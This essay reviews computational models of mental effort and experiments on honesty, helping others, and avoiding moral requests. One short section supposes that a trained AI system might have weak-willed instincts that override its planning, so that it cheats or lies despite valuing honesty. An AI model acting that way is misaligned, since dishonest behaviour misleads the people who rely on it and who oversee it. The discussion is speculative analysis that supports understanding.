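Otto and colleagues compare three explanations of why mental effort is costly. The first is that the brain can't use the same resources for everything at once. Sharing resources between tasks helps people apply what they learn in one task to another, but it also makes the tasks interfere with each other when people do them at the same time. Cognitive control prevents this interference by giving one task priority. The cost of control is an opportunity cost, which is what the person could have gained from the next-best use of the same resources.

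In its simplest form, the opportunity-cost explanation doesn't account for why harder levels of the N-back feel worse. If the next-best activity is daydreaming, worth two points a minute, a person gives up two points a minute at every level, so the 3-back should feel no worse than the 2-back. The explanation works if easier levels leave some room to daydream. A person would give up one point a minute on a 1-back that left half their capacity free, and two on a 3-back that left none free. But unless someone can measure spare capacity independently, the explanation could fit almost any pattern of preferences. Otto and colleagues likewise say that the definition of opportunity cost may be too loose.

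The explanation fits other findings better. It predicts that holding one piece of information for a long time will be effortful, because it occupies shared machinery. People do prefer memory tasks with frequent updating to ones that require holding information steady. They also avoid switching between tasks that use the same stimuli and responses, where interference should be worst.

A value could lower the effort cost of honesty in this way only if honest answers used less shared capacity or interfered less with other tasks. It could raise the cost of lying only if lies used more capacity, for example because the liar must keep both the true story and the false one in mind. Opportunity costs also make the two models of values harder to tell apart. Suppose someone counts extra points for honest answers, and the best alternative to working on a lie is working on an honest answer. The person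 would give up those points by lying, so a reward for honesty would look like an added cost of lying.

The second explanation treats effort as the cost of processing information. A volunteer has some expectation about the right response before a letter appears and a better-informed belief afterward. The cost is proportional to the KL divergence of the later belief from the earlier one. Going from complete uncertainty to certainty has a divergence of 0.69 with two equally likely options and 1.39 with four, so this explanation predicts more effort when there are more possible responses.

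The N-back has only two responses at every level, "match" and "no match". If both are equally likely, finding the right one has a divergence of 0.69 whether N is one or three. To explain why people prefer the easier levels, the theory has to count changes in memory that don't show up in the current response. Otto and colleagues do this by including the sequence of recent letters, which gets longer as N increases. The theory also attributes effort to updating beliefs, so it doesn't readily explain why people find it harder to hold information steady than to update it.

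On this view, a value would have to change what the brain expects before the brain acts. If a person strongly expects to answer honestly, a lie requires much more change than an honest answer. The default-policy models apply the same idea to actions.

The third explanation draws on network control theory, which engineers use to calculate the energy needed to push a network into a particular state. Automatic behavior uses patterns of brain activity that are easy to reach from the brain's usual state. Controlled behavior takes more energy because it depends on rare or unstable patterns, which are hard to reach or maintain. A 2-back requires more of these unstable patterns than a 1-back, so the theory directly explains why it takes more effort. Under this theory, both updating and holding information can take effort.

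However, it doesn't specify what the patterns of activity represent. Its basic version also assumes that the brain can perfectly track how much energy it is using, which is hard to reconcile with how little strain people feel in absorbing work. One proposed solution is that people feel how inefficient their effort is, meaning how much energy they use relative to the progress they make. That would explain why absorbing work feels easy, but it would also make felt effort a poor measure of energy use.

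Mental work also uses a modest amount of energy. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, but roughly 80 percent of that goes to basic upkeep whatever the person is doing, so mental work can change only the rest.

On this account, a value such as honesty would have to change the brain's wiring so that states leading to honest behavior became easier to reach or more stable. Long practice might do this, but a sudden decision to care about honesty couldn't do it by itself.

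The N-back can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because all three predict that people will prefer the 1-back to the 2-back. Otto and colleagues trained one artificial neural network on each task, with random distractions in both, and found that the 2-back network had the larger KL divergence, the tighter bottleneck and the greater distance to travel between states, which they use as a rough stand-in for energy. The explanations are also partly compatible, since changing a belief takes energy in any physical system. Otto and colleagues propose calculating each cost from recordings of brain activity and checking which best predicts people's ratings.

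### How honesty could become the default

Models with a default policy explain most clearly how a value could change an effort cost, because they specify both what the cost is and how it can change. Piray and Daw argue that the brain has a default policy because it makes planning easier. In a maze, the best turn now depends on the best turn at the next junction, and so on, which soon becomes too much to calculate. An agent can avoid most of this work by storing a map of where its default policy tends to lead and adjusting its plans around that map. In this model, the effort cost is a side effect of the shortcut rather than the use of a limited resource.

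The same model accounts for the Stroop task. People read words far more often than they name ink colors, so the default policy makes reading likely and naming unlikely. Reliable naming requires a large departure from the default. The agent departs only partway, so it makes some mistakes, but it makes fewer when correct answers earn more. Piray and Daw compare this result with an experiment on 20 people, in which the prospect of money also reduced errors.

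Their default policy can learn from experience by moving a small step toward each choice the agent makes. In some of their simulations, the step was one percent of the remaining distance. If honesty worked this way, an agent whose default was evenly split between honesty and dishonesty would need about 230 honest acts in a row to make its default 95 percent honest. About 65 dishonest acts in a row would then bring it back to even. The one percent is a convenient number, not an estimate of how fast people learn, but the ratio between the two counts would be about the same for any small step. Because each step is a fraction of the remaining distance, a dishonest act moves a strongly honest default further than another honest act would.

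Such a habit can help or hurt. Piray and Daw trained an agent to find a goal in one room of a four-room building. The trained agent did better than one with no habits when they moved the goal within that room, but when they moved it to another room, the agent kept entering the old room and did worse. A habit of honesty might likewise carry over to new situations that resemble those where the agent learned it, and be of little use elsewhere.

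Moskovitz and colleagues give another reason for a default policy, which is that simple descriptions of past behavior often help in new situations. Their agent maximizes:

expected reward − λ × (complexity of the habit + departure from the habit)

The model again measures departure from habit as a KL divergence, and a new term penalizes complicated habits. In the Stroop task, the agent's habit network learned to respond to the printed word and ignore the instruction to name the ink. The other network overrode it when necessary, and the two diverged most when the agent had to name the ink color of a word that spelled a different color. The agent also responded most slowly on these trials, as people do. When it could choose between sets of trials, it preferred those with fewer conflicts.

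The penalty on complexity limits which values can become habits. A habit network can learn a simple rule like "tell the truth", but exceptions for surprise parties, fiction and undercover police work would make the rule too complex, so the agent would need control to handle those cases well.

Practice can also reverse which of two tasks takes effort. In one experiment, volunteers learned to call certain shapes by the names of colors. At first, the real color of a shape interfered with naming the shape. After long training, they named shapes faster than colors, and the shape interfered with naming the color. The effort depended on how much practice people had with each task, not on the task itself. The agent built by Moskovitz and colleagues showed a similar reversal after 44,000 training trials.

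A reward can produce this practice. If an animal has been pressing a lever for food and the experimenter starts giving it food regardless, the animal gradually stops pressing. The longer it has earned food this way, the longer it takes to stop. Moskovitz and colleagues reproduced this in an agent whose habit network slowly copies its control network. At first, only the control network favors the rewarded act. Once the habit network favors it too, stopping takes effort because it means departing from the habit.

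A value could therefore start as a reward term and become an effort cost. A child might at first tell the truth for praise and later do so out of habit, even when nobody praises them. The break-even test described earlier could track this change. The line would become steeper as the habit formed, and it would start lower if the original reward faded. A researcher who ran the test only once could mistake a stage in learning for a permanent feature of the agent.

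An act may become an agent's default without practice. In one experiment that Piray and Daw simulate, rats learned that certain signals came before certain foods. Separately, they learned to press levers for the same foods. When a signal later appeared, the rats tended to press the lever for the matching food, even when they were full. In the model, the signals changed the default by changing what the agent expected to happen next. With no reward at stake, the agent followed that default.

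This works because the model's default is partly about outcomes. In Jensen's general form, the control cost depends on how the situations an agent will reach differ from those it would have reached by default. A lie and an honest answer that led to exactly the same situation would therefore have the same control cost. Lying can have a higher control cost only if the description of the situation includes that the agent lied.

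### Effort that people seek out

All of these models subtract effort from an option's value, but people also run marathons and solve puzzles for fun. In *The Effort Paradox*, Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018) argue that effort can add to an option's value as well as reduce it. People value furniture more if they built it themselves, and rats value food more if they worked harder for it. Locusts show a similar preference, so complex rationalizations for wasted work can't be the whole explanation.

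Inzlicht and colleagues suggest two ways to add this to the EVC formula. One increases the worth of an outcome in proportion to the effort spent on it, which makes success sweeter and failure more bitter. The other gives effort a reward of its own:

worth of effort = reward from effort − cost of effort

The difference matters when the outcome is worth nothing. In the ink-naming example, suppose each unit of control makes a correct answer worth 20 percent more to one person, and brings another person two points directly. Either change would raise the intensity the person chooses from one to two. If correct answers stop earning points, the first person stops trying, because raising a value of zero by 20 percent still leaves zero. The second still chooses an intensity of one, which brings two points and costs one. Inzlicht and colleagues find more evidence for the first pattern than for the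 second, though studies in which children and rats learned to work harder on unrelated tasks provide some support for the second.

A discount on the cost of effort is hard to identify from people's choices, because choices reveal only the difference between the reward from effort and its cost. If someone becomes more willing to do the hard work of being honest, the work may have become easier, or they may have come to enjoy it. *Effort paradox redux*, by Inzlicht, Campbell and Saunders, also argues that effort is both costly and valued, so a modeler can't avoid the problem by leaving out either the cost or the reward.

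*Do people really avoid effort?* (André et al., 2026) argues that people avoid wasting effort, much as they avoid wasting money, but don't dislike effort at all. André summarizes the evidence in Neuroscience News' *Humans Avoid Wasted Effort Rather Than Exertion*. Ten-month-old babies who watch an adult persevere at a hard task try harder themselves. Six-year-olds smile more after succeeding at something difficult than at something easy. People and animals prefer the easier of two options only when both bring the same reward.

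The evidence from children does suggest that effort isn't unpleasant from birth. However, any effort-cost model predicts the last point. People will pay more for something they want more, but the price still matters to them. An agent that treats effort as a neutral expense still subtracts it, so the EVC formula loses only its emotional interpretation.

There is also evidence that mental effort usually feels bad. Simply Psychology's *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Association Between Mental Effort and Negative Affect* summarizes a 2024 analysis of 358 tasks and 4,670 people, which found a strong association between mental effort and negative feelings, regardless of people's education or how well their skills fit the task. This doesn't show that the effort itself caused the feelings, since demanding tasks also bring more mistakes. But if André is right that effort is neutral, something else,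 such as those mistakes, must explain the association.

If people mainly avoid wasting effort, valuing honesty would make honest work more attractive by giving the effort a purpose. This would be a reward term, because the honest act would take as much effort as before but the person would consider it better spent.

### Feelings instead of effort costs

Shenhav, who helped develop the EVC theory, has since proposed a different account of motivation in *The affective gradient hypothesis*. On this account, only feelings give an option its worth, whether they are strong emotions or mild, nearly neutral feelings. When people imagine a future situation, they also have some sense of how it would feel, and they act to approach situations that feel better and avoid those that feel worse. Someone writing a grant application might imagine winning the grant, missing the deadline and eating lunch. Each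 possible action makes some of these situations more likely, and the person chooses between actions based on how the situations would feel, without a separate, unfeeling calculation.

*The Affective Gradient Hypothesis (Amitai Shenhav)* (Hadi, 2026) reports a talk in which Shenhav argued that anxious people may also avoid demanding work because they keep imagining failure and how it would feel, even if the effort itself is not too costly for them. Recent data from Shenhav's laboratory suggest that imagined failure is an important cause of avoidance.

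The EVC formula treats failure as an outcome, so it counts toward the payoff and not the cost of control. Suppose a volunteer answers 95 percent of 1-back trials correctly and 75 percent of 3-back trials, and each mistake feels as bad as losing eight points. The expected pain of failure is then 0.4 points per trial in the 1-back and 2 points in the 3-back. The volunteer would give up as much as 1.6 points per trial to avoid the harder task, even if effort had no cost. An experimenter who looked only at the choice would mistake this aversion to failure for an effort cost.

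A comparison task could help separate effort from fear of failure. Otto and colleagues note that identifying a blurry picture can be difficult but take little effort. An experimenter could adjust the blur until people made as many mistakes as they do in the 3-back. If they gave up as much money to avoid the pictures as to avoid the 3-back, fear of failure would explain their choices better than effort. If they gave up much less, the difference would be evidence for an effort cost.

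Shenhav's account suggests another way people might hold a value. A person listening to a talk doesn't usually think about walking out. If the thought does occur, it immediately feels terrible, and the person stays. Shenhav's group calls this an affective cliff. Lying could work the same way for an honest person, who would seldom think of it and would recoil when they did. This would look like a habit of honesty, since the person would show no sign of struggling against temptation. But they would avoid lying because of how bad it would feel, which is a reward term. That feeling should still deter lying when departing from a habit takes very little effort.

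At the talk, the philosopher Rosa Cao asked whether all this was just reinforcement learning with good feelings as the reward. Shenhav partly agreed, but said that standard reinforcement learning requires too much advance knowledge of which actions are worth taking. He raised a similar objection to explaining behavior through habits. Even brushing one's teeth involves interruptions and competing goals, and people seem unlikely to have a stored response for every combination.

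If he is right, habits can explain only a small part of honest behavior. The objection is weaker against a default policy of the kind Piray and Daw describe, because that policy only makes some responses easier than others and doesn't have to supply a finished one. The agent still plans around interruptions.

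## Whether people's values raise the reward or lower the effort

In theories of mental effort, a person's values can add reward, lower the cost of effort, or do both. Telling which of these happens in people is a measurement problem familiar from animal experiments. A rat presses a lever for food, and each pellet takes more presses than the last, until the rat gives up. As *Putting desire on a budget* explains, researchers traditionally used the point at which the rat gave up to measure how much it wanted the food. But a rat might also hold out longer because pressing bothers it less. Kindness is ambiguous in the same way. *Effort produces after-effects costly for others but valued for self* describes a framework in which people help others either because they are very sensitive to other people's welfare or because they are less sensitive to their own costs.

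### Separating reward from effort

One choice can't tell these explanations apart, so researchers offer people many combinations of pay and work and fit an equation to their choices. A simple version is:

log-odds of accepting = a·R − k·E + v

Here R is the pay, E is the effort, and a and k are the weights a person gives to each. The constant v covers anything that makes the person favor the act regardless of pay and effort. A value that acts as a reward raises v, and one that discounts effort lowers k. A person might also accept more offers because they care more about pay, which raises a.

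Suppose someone starts with a = 1, k = 1 and v = 0. The table shows how often they would accept each of three offers, and how each change would affect this.

| | 4 points for 3 units of effort | 4 points for 6 units | No points for 3 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relevant value | 73% | 12% | 5% |
| Reward term (v = 1.5) | 92% | 38% | 18% |
| Discount (k = 0.5) | 92% | 73% | 18% |
| More weight on pay (a = 1.375) | 92% | 38% | 5% |

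All three changes have the same effect under the original offer. We can identify the person with the discount by doubling the effort, and the person who cares more about pay by removing the pay.

People often respond differently to the same offer on different occasions, and the fitted weights depend on how consistent they are. If someone came to care twice as much about pay but also chose twice as erratically, the fitted weight on pay would stay the same and the fitted weight on effort would halve. Researchers can therefore estimate how much pay makes up for a unit of effort, but they can't tell which of the two underlying weights has changed. They can still distinguish a reward term from a discount, because a reward term doesn't change that exchange rate. This ambiguity matters when a value changes how much a payment is worth, as it might when the money goes to someone else.

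In *A computational account*, Bioud, Tasu and Pessiglione fitted an equation of this kind to people's choices about running on a treadmill for money. The coefficient was 4.1 for pay and −1.1 for the energy the run would take. Both coefficients were clearly different from zero, so people were weighing both pay and effort. The sizes of the coefficients depend on the range of payments and slopes offered, so they don't show that people generally care more about money than effort.

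### Are reward and effort separate in the brain?

If the brain handled reward and effort identically, the distinction between the two models might be only a convenience for modelers. *Machine learning approaches to uncover the neural mechanisms of motivated behaviour* (Trinh, 2025) estimated each participant's sensitivity to effort and to reward, and compared these with the structure of the fibers that connect brain regions. The two sensitivities were related to fibers in largely different places, overlapping only in a tract that runs from the supplementary motor area, which helps prepare movements, toward the spinal cord. This suggests that the brain handles reward and effort somewhat separately, but two noisy measurements could also produce associations in different places by chance.

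Drug experiments provide stronger evidence because researchers change something instead of only observing it. Many of them concern dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal to each other. *Dopamine Promotes Cognitive Effort* (Westbrook, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2020) reports that methylphenidate, the stimulant sold as Ritalin, made people more willing to do demanding mental work. According to Inverse's *Ritalin study explains the relationship between dopamine and achieving goals*, the participants were 50 young adults, and the work was the N-back memory task. The researchers also tracked where people looked while deciding. Methylphenidate made the benefits influence people's choices more. It had a larger effect on motivation in people whose brains had less capacity to make dopamine.

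This looks like a change on the reward side, which fits the wider literature. *What Is the Relationship between Dopamine and Effort?* (Walton and Bouret, 2019) found a consensus there that dopamine mainly signals future reward and responds less to the effort ahead.

But some findings point to the effort side. *Neurochemical drivers of effort* describes Parkinson's patients whose dopamine medication made them less likely to avoid demanding mental tasks, even when nobody offered them a reward. The medication couldn't have done this just by making offered rewards more attractive, although it might have made success more satisfying. *Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning* (Westbrook, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2025) reported that dopamine can reduce sensitivity to effort costs that the task doesn't state openly. So dopamine probably affects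 both reward and effort, and the brain separates the two only partly. These experiments make it plausible that a value could change one more than the other, but they don't indicate which, and none of them tested a moral value.

### Goals that feel easier

Psychologists call a goal autonomous when it comes from a person's own interests and values, and controlled when it comes from rewards, punishments, fear or shame. People tend to make faster progress toward autonomous goals. *Living well* describes two explanations: people may put more sustained effort into such goals, or pursuing them may feel easier and more natural. In the second explanation, a person's values seem to lower the effort that a goal takes.

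A study of 176 university students gives some support to the idea that people's values lower the effort. Early in a semester, each student named three goals and explained why they were pursuing them. At two monthly follow-ups, the students reported how easy each goal felt and how much effort they were putting in, and at the end they reported their progress. When the researchers compared each student's goals with one another, the ones that best fitted the student's values felt easier. This comparison rules out the possibility that some students simply find everything easy, but students may still come to value whatever they find easy.

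An experiment in which 111 people pursued a competitive cycling goal gave a different result. People with more autonomous motives did better because they consciously put in more effort, and how easy the effort felt didn't explain their success. About half of the participants also learned to imagine obstacles in advance and plan how to respond. This training reduced obstacles, and people with fewer obstacles found the goal easier to pursue but were no more likely to reach it.

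The two results may reflect different kinds of goals. People do well in a race by pushing themselves close to their limits, while many goals at university depend on repeating modest actions, where ease might matter more. Greater effort is also consistent with values lowering the effort cost. In the earlier example, the agent that checked its work put in twice as much effort when the effort cost was halved.

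Fatigue is harder to explain with either model. *More Effort, Less Fatigue* links interest in a task to greater effort and less mental fatigue. In the checking example, the agent's original effort cost four points in total. The discount and the reward term each doubled that effort, raising the total cost to eight points with the discount and sixteen with the reward term. If fatigue follows total cost, the agent should end up more tired in both cases. Interest may therefore make the effort itself rewarding, or it may change how effort feels without changing how much of a limited resource it uses. A discount would reduce the total cost if the amount of work were fixed, as when a student has one set of problems to finish.

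### Honesty with and without a struggle

Someone who passes up a profitable lie may have resisted the temptation or may never have felt it. Greene and Paxton (2009), in *Patterns of neural activity associated with honest and dishonest moral decisions*, call these explanations "will" and "grace". To compare the two, they asked people in a brain scanner to predict computerized coin flips, under the cover story that the experiment tested whether people could see the future. People won money when they were right and lost money when they were wrong. On some trials, they recorded their prediction before the flip. On others, they kept it to themselves and later reported whether it had been right, so they could lie.

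Of the 35 people in the analysis, 14 claimed to be right so often, 84 percent of the time on average, that luck was a very unlikely explanation. Greene and Paxton compared them with the 14 people who claimed the fewest correct predictions, 52 percent on average, and treated the remaining seven as ambiguous. The important trials are the ones where people admitted they had lost.

| Group | Response time when they could have lied | Response time when they could not |
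|---|---|---|
| Honest | 556 milliseconds | 580 milliseconds |
| Dishonest | 800 milliseconds | 611 milliseconds |

The honest group took no longer to admit a loss when they could have lied about it than when they couldn't. Their scans showed no extra activity in regions associated with control, even when Greene and Paxton used a much more lenient statistical threshold. The dishonest group took longer when they could have lied, and their control regions were more active. All 14 honest people said afterward that they had known they could cheat.

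Fourteen people are too few to show that honesty took no extra control. However, the same comparison found a clear effect in a dishonest group of the same size, so the honest group probably needed less control than the dishonest one. Greene and Paxton also built a formula from brain activity that accounted for 79 percent of the variation in how often people lied. They chose its measures from 20 candidates, which is a lot for 35 people, so the close fit may be partly due to chance.

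The dishonest group's occasional honesty looks like willpower. Greene and Paxton call it "limited honesty" and apply the grace hypothesis only to people who were honest throughout. National Geographic's *Will vs. Grace* casts doubt on that distinction. The results could also mean that some people are honest by will and others by grace.

Speer, Smidts and Boksem (2020), in *Cognitive control increases honesty in cheaters*, found evidence for this. They showed 40 people pairs of pictures and paid them for reporting that they had found three differences. Some pairs had only one or two, so the researchers could identify each lie, which isn't possible with coin flips. People cheated on 26 percent of their opportunities on average, but half of them cheated on 14 percent or less. Activity in the left inferior frontal gyrus, a region involved in cognitive control, was associated with honest answers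 among people who cheated a lot and with cheating among people who seldom cheated.

The fitted equation suggests that the second pattern was more common. For a person who cheated an average amount, each unit of activity in this region was associated with a 0.42 increase in the log-odds of cheating. That figure fell by 0.38 for each step up in how much a person cheated. If a step is one standard deviation, as it seems to be, the association reverses only for people who cheated on more than about 55 percent of their opportunities. Control was therefore associated with honesty in a small group of frequent cheaters and with dishonesty in most other people. Because these are correlations, the region may have been active because a choice was difficult, without determining what the person chose.

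Speer, Smidts and Boksem (2021) reached the same conclusion in a further study, *Cognitive control promotes either honesty or dishonesty, depending on one's moral default*. Tests by other researchers would be stronger evidence. In *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, Reis, Pfister and Foerster (2022) had people report private die rolls for money while remembering strings of letters. Longer strings made people more honest in two of the three experiments. Time pressure, which also limits deliberation, has increased honesty in some studies and reduced it in others. *Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty*, from 2026, still describes the evidence as conflicting.

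A memory load plausibly makes effort more burdensome. In the earlier comparison, that change made the agent with the honest default more honest and the agent with the reward term less honest. Reis and colleagues usually found more honesty under memory load, which fits an honest default. The result would also make sense if lying took extra thought, since lies would then be harder to tell when memory is full. But misreporting a die roll takes very little invention, so an honest default seems more likely here.

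Grace doesn't prove that honesty is a habit. Someone may feel no temptation because money gained by lying is worth little to them, or because lying would feel terrible. When honest people in the picture experiment had a chance to cheat, they showed more activity in brain regions associated with thinking about oneself. Speer and colleagues take this as a sign that these people were protecting their image of themselves as good. A good self-image would be a reward. But the same regions are active in many kinds of thinking, so we can't tell from the scans whether this was the motive.

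The size of the payment had no detectable effect on how often people cheated, but they cheated less when the lie was bigger. They cheated on 36 percent of the pairs with two differences and 16 percent of those with one. In both the habit model and the reward model, higher stakes should lead to more lying. Either the payments varied too little to matter, or people care about how far they stray from the truth, which a model with only "honest" and "dishonest" as options leaves out.

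### Hurting strangers and working for them

The clearest evidence that values change rewards comes from experiments in which the effort stays the same. In *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*, Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues asked people to choose between options with different amounts of money and different numbers of painful electric shocks. The money always went to the person choosing, but the shocks went either to them or to an anonymous stranger. Most people gave up more money to spare the stranger than to spare themselves. According to a later review, *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, the model that best fitted the choices used separate numbers for each person's aversion to their own pain and to the stranger's.

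Aversion to harming the stranger is a cost in the everyday sense, but here it counts as part of the reward, because people are weighing the result of their choice. Choosing fewer shocks takes no less work than choosing more, so the aversion isn't an effort cost.

*Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making* (Volz, Welborn and colleagues, 2017) replicated the finding with 63 people. Participants accepted fewer offers of money for shocks when a stranger would get the shocks than when they would get the shocks themselves. The study also tested the reverse trade, in which participants got the shocks and the stranger got the money, and participants accepted these offers least often. People who gave up a lot of money to spare the stranger weren't especially willing to suffer for the stranger's benefit. A single number for "how much this person cares about others" would therefore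 predict their choices badly.

Volz and colleagues also describe a later experiment by Crockett and others, in which activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex tracked the profit people made from hurting someone else but not the profit they made from hurting themselves. Its connections with the striatum, a region that responds to reward, were linked to a change in how the striatum responded to the money. Perhaps money from harming others is discounted in proportion to its amount, which differs slightly from subtracting a fixed amount for the harm. If ten dollars feels like six, twenty dollars might feel like twelve with a proportional discount and sixteen with a fixed subtraction. Offering more money would be less persuasive with the proportional discount, but in both cases the person's values have changed the reward.

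People look less generous when helping takes physical work. Lockwood, Abdurahman and colleagues (2021), in *Aging Increases Prosocial Motivation for Effort*, asked 95 younger and 92 older adults whether they would squeeze a handgrip at 30 to 70 percent of their maximum strength to earn credits for themselves or for someone else. The younger adults chose hard work more often when the credits were their own, and they squeezed less hard for the other person. *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* reports a similar pattern in a task where people clicked boxes on a screen. The recipient of the money had about as large an effect as the amount of work required, and the gap between working for oneself and working for someone else grew as the work got harder.

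That gap may grow simply because people value another person's money less than their own, rather than because effort feels more costly when it is for someone else. In the equation from the start of this section, suppose a person has the same effort cost in both cases but counts the other person's money at half its value. For six points and one unit of effort, they accept 99 percent of the time for themselves and 88 percent for the other person. For six points and four units of effort, those rates fall to 88 and 27 percent. The gap grows from 11 percentage points to 61, although the effort cost is the same whoever gets the money. At low effort, nearly every offer is good enough to accept, so the two rates can't differ much.

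A newer experiment fits this explanation. *Avoiding Pain to Others Motivates Effortful Prosocial Behavior* reports that people worked just as hard to reduce a stranger's pain as to reduce their own. If helping a stranger raised the effort cost itself, people should have worked less for strangers here too. But two differences may have canceled out, because the experiments with shocks suggest that people may mind a stranger's pain more than their own, which could make up for a higher effort cost. To check this, an experimenter could first measure how much money each person would give up to prevent each kind of pain, and then compare how hard they worked to prevent pains they valued equally.

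### When the reward changes the effort

The equations so far assume that people judge the reward and the effort separately. Bioud and colleagues tested this assumption in their treadmill experiments. They showed 22 adults who exercised regularly a cartoon of a runner on a route with changing speeds and slopes. Each route came with a payment between one cent and five euros, and the payment was unrelated to the route. Participants decided whether they would run it and then estimated how much energy it would take. They had practiced on the treadmill and received feedback on earlier estimates, and they could earn a bonus for accuracy.

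Higher pay led people to give higher estimates of the effort. The researchers had expected them to underestimate it, as people often do when they are excited about a plan. The effect was modest, with a coefficient of 2.0 compared with 15 for the energy the route actually took. A second experiment with 24 new participants replicated it, with a coefficient of 2.8 for pay, even though an animated slot machine made it obvious that the payment and the route were unrelated. The threat of losing money also raised the estimates.

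Bioud and colleagues tested several explanations. People who believed more strongly that rewards in life depend on effort didn't show a larger effect. Exciting music didn't raise the estimates, so general excitement was an unlikely cause. They favor the explanation that people partly confuse the effort a task requires with the effort they would be willing to spend on it.

In one version of the model, a person works out the most effort that the payment would justify and mixes that number into their estimate of the effort required. Suppose a route takes ten units of energy, the payment would justify twenty, and the estimate is nine parts the true effort to one part the justified effort. The person then expects the route to take eleven units. Because the estimate moves toward the break-even point but never passes it, this mistake alone can't make a good offer look bad. But it does make good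 offers look less good, so a person whose choices are somewhat random will turn down more of them.

The finding is a reason to be careful about using people's ratings of effort to study their values. Someone who cares more about honesty may expect honest work to be harder just because they are willing to do more of it. A bias like this would have made the students rate their most valued goals as harder, so the fact that they rated them as easier is a little more convincing. It is still unclear whether the bias applies to mental work, or to effort that people are already making.

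Rewards can also change how people feel about effort later. Most experiments pay people for good results, which rewards ability as well as effort. *The pleasure of effort* describes a newer design in which people did memory tasks of varying difficulty, and one group received rewards that depended on how hard their heart and blood vessels were working. After this kind of training, people are more willing to take on demanding tasks, even when doing so brings no immediate external reward. The usual explanation is that effort becomes rewarding because it has so often come before a reward, but a lower effort cost would lead to the same choices. Either way, being rewarded changed something that is fixed in a simple model.

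### Which model fits people better

Whether values raise the reward or lower the effort seems to depend on the value. For concern about other people's pain, the evidence favors the reward model. The experiments with shocks kept effort constant, a second laboratory replicated the main result, and the model can explain people's reluctance to work for strangers without a separate effort cost. For everyday honesty, an effort cost in the form of a habit explains more. It accounts for people who admit their losses without visible struggle, and for those who become more honest when they have less capacity to think. The evidence for this is weaker, because much of it comes from small brain-imaging studies, and a strong dislike of lying could produce the same lack of struggle.

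The idea that values act as a discount on effort has the least support. It rests mostly on people's own reports of how easy their goals feel, and in the cycling experiment, ease didn't explain success.

The break-even test described earlier could give a firmer answer for honesty. Speer and colleagues varied the pay, and Reis and colleagues varied the memory load. An experiment that varied both, with pay differences large enough to change people's behavior, could estimate how much of a person's honesty is reward and how much is habit. It would need a separate estimate for each person, since some people appear to be honest by default and others dishonest.

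### Could an AI have a weak will?

People whose honesty takes willpower have a commitment that conflicts with their habits. Scott Alexander's *Willpower, Human and Machine*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, suggests that trained AI systems might end up in the same position. Training might first produce something like instincts, meaning quick tricks and reflexes that work well enough. A planning part that pursues goals might develop later, on top of these instincts. At first it would be worse than the instincts at most tasks, so the system would learn to rely mostly on the instincts. With enough training, the system should learn to rely more on the planner, but the instincts might still override it in some situations.

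Alexander offers this as a guess, based on an account of human willpower that he isn't sure is true. He contrasts it with the single-minded AI in many stories about AI risk, which directs every action toward one goal. He expects such systems eventually, but thinks weak-willed ones might come first.

The log-odds formula distinguishes a weak-willed agent from one that is honest only out of habit. Suppose a weak-willed agent has a reward term of three points for honesty but a dishonest default, with log-odds of minus three, and the stakes are one point. At a price of effort of one, it is honest 27 percent of the time. If the price rises to five, it follows its default more closely and is honest only 7 percent of the time. If the price falls to 0.2, it is honest more than 99.9 percent of the time. More computing power would make this agent more honest, whereas the agent with only an honest habit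 became less honest when the price of effort fell. A developer who saw a system cheat would therefore need to know which kind of agent it was before deciding whether more time to think would help.

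## Seeking occasions to act well, or avoiding them

Two agents can make the same choice and still differ in whether they want to face it. The coding agent with the reward term and the one with the surcharge both repaired the program, but the first ended up with five more points. If they could decline the task, the number of points each would give up to get it or avoid it would help distinguish them. Economists have run this kind of test on people, mostly with requests for money.

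### What a request is worth

Suppose a charity asks two people for five dollars each. Anna gets satisfaction from donating that she values at six dollars. She gives, comes out one dollar ahead, and would pay up to a dollar to make sure the charity asked her. Ben gets no satisfaction from giving, but refusing would feel as bad to him as losing six dollars. He gives too, because losing five is better than losing six, but he would pay up to five dollars to avoid the request.

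Many people have some of both motives. If giving costs c and brings a reward of R, and refusing brings a penalty of P, then:

- a person gives when R + P is greater than c
- the request is worth R − c to someone who gives, and −P to someone who refuses

Donations therefore depend only on the sum of the two motives. But a person welcomes the request only if R alone is greater than c, so the effort they make to seek out or avoid the request is evidence of which motive they have.

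Avoidance doesn't prove that a value is an effort cost. Ben might stay away because refusing would take great effort, or because he would feel guilty about refusing, which is a negative reward. The test indicates whether the value is attached to the good act or the bad one. To distinguish guilt from effort, a researcher would still have to change how much weight Ben gives to effort.

A habit of giving can also lead an agent to avoid requests. In the earlier log-odds model, suppose the price of effort is one and a gift costs five points. An agent with an even default and a reward term of six gives 73 percent of the time. An agent with no reward term, but with default log-odds of six in favor of giving, also gives 73 percent of the time. The first would pay 0.6 points to get the request, while the second would pay 4.7 points to avoid it. This assumes that the second agent sees the request coming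 and that avoiding it doesn't itself go against the agent's habits.

### Leaving the game quietly

In the dictator game, an experimenter gives one volunteer, the "dictator", some money to divide with an anonymous stranger who has no say. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, had 40 students decide how to divide $10. They then offered each dictator $9 to leave the game. If the dictator left, the stranger would get nothing and never learn about the game.

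A dictator who cares only about who gets how much money should not take $9 to leave the game, because a selfish dictator can stay and keep all $10, and a generous one can stay, keep $9 and give the stranger $1. Yet 11 of the 40 dictators left, including nine who had planned to share. In a second experiment, 9 of 21 left. Across the two experiments, 17 of the 43 dictators who had planned to share took the $9 instead.

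The researchers also ran a private version, in which the stranger would receive any gift as an unexplained extra payment for another task. Only 1 of 24 dictators left this game, and that person had planned to give nothing. If people had wanted to escape a difficult decision, or had taken the $9 just because someone offered it, they should have left the private game too. Dana and colleagues conclude that the dictators wanted to avoid the stranger's expectations.

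They suggest that a dictator's payoff is the money kept minus a penalty for each dollar by which the gift differs from what the dictator thinks the stranger expects. Suppose the stranger expects $5 and each missing dollar feels like losing 50 cents. Leaving is worth $9, more than keeping everything ($7.50) or sharing equally ($5). A dictator who found each missing dollar as bad as losing $2 would share equally if they had to play, but would also rather leave, so both dictators resemble Ben.

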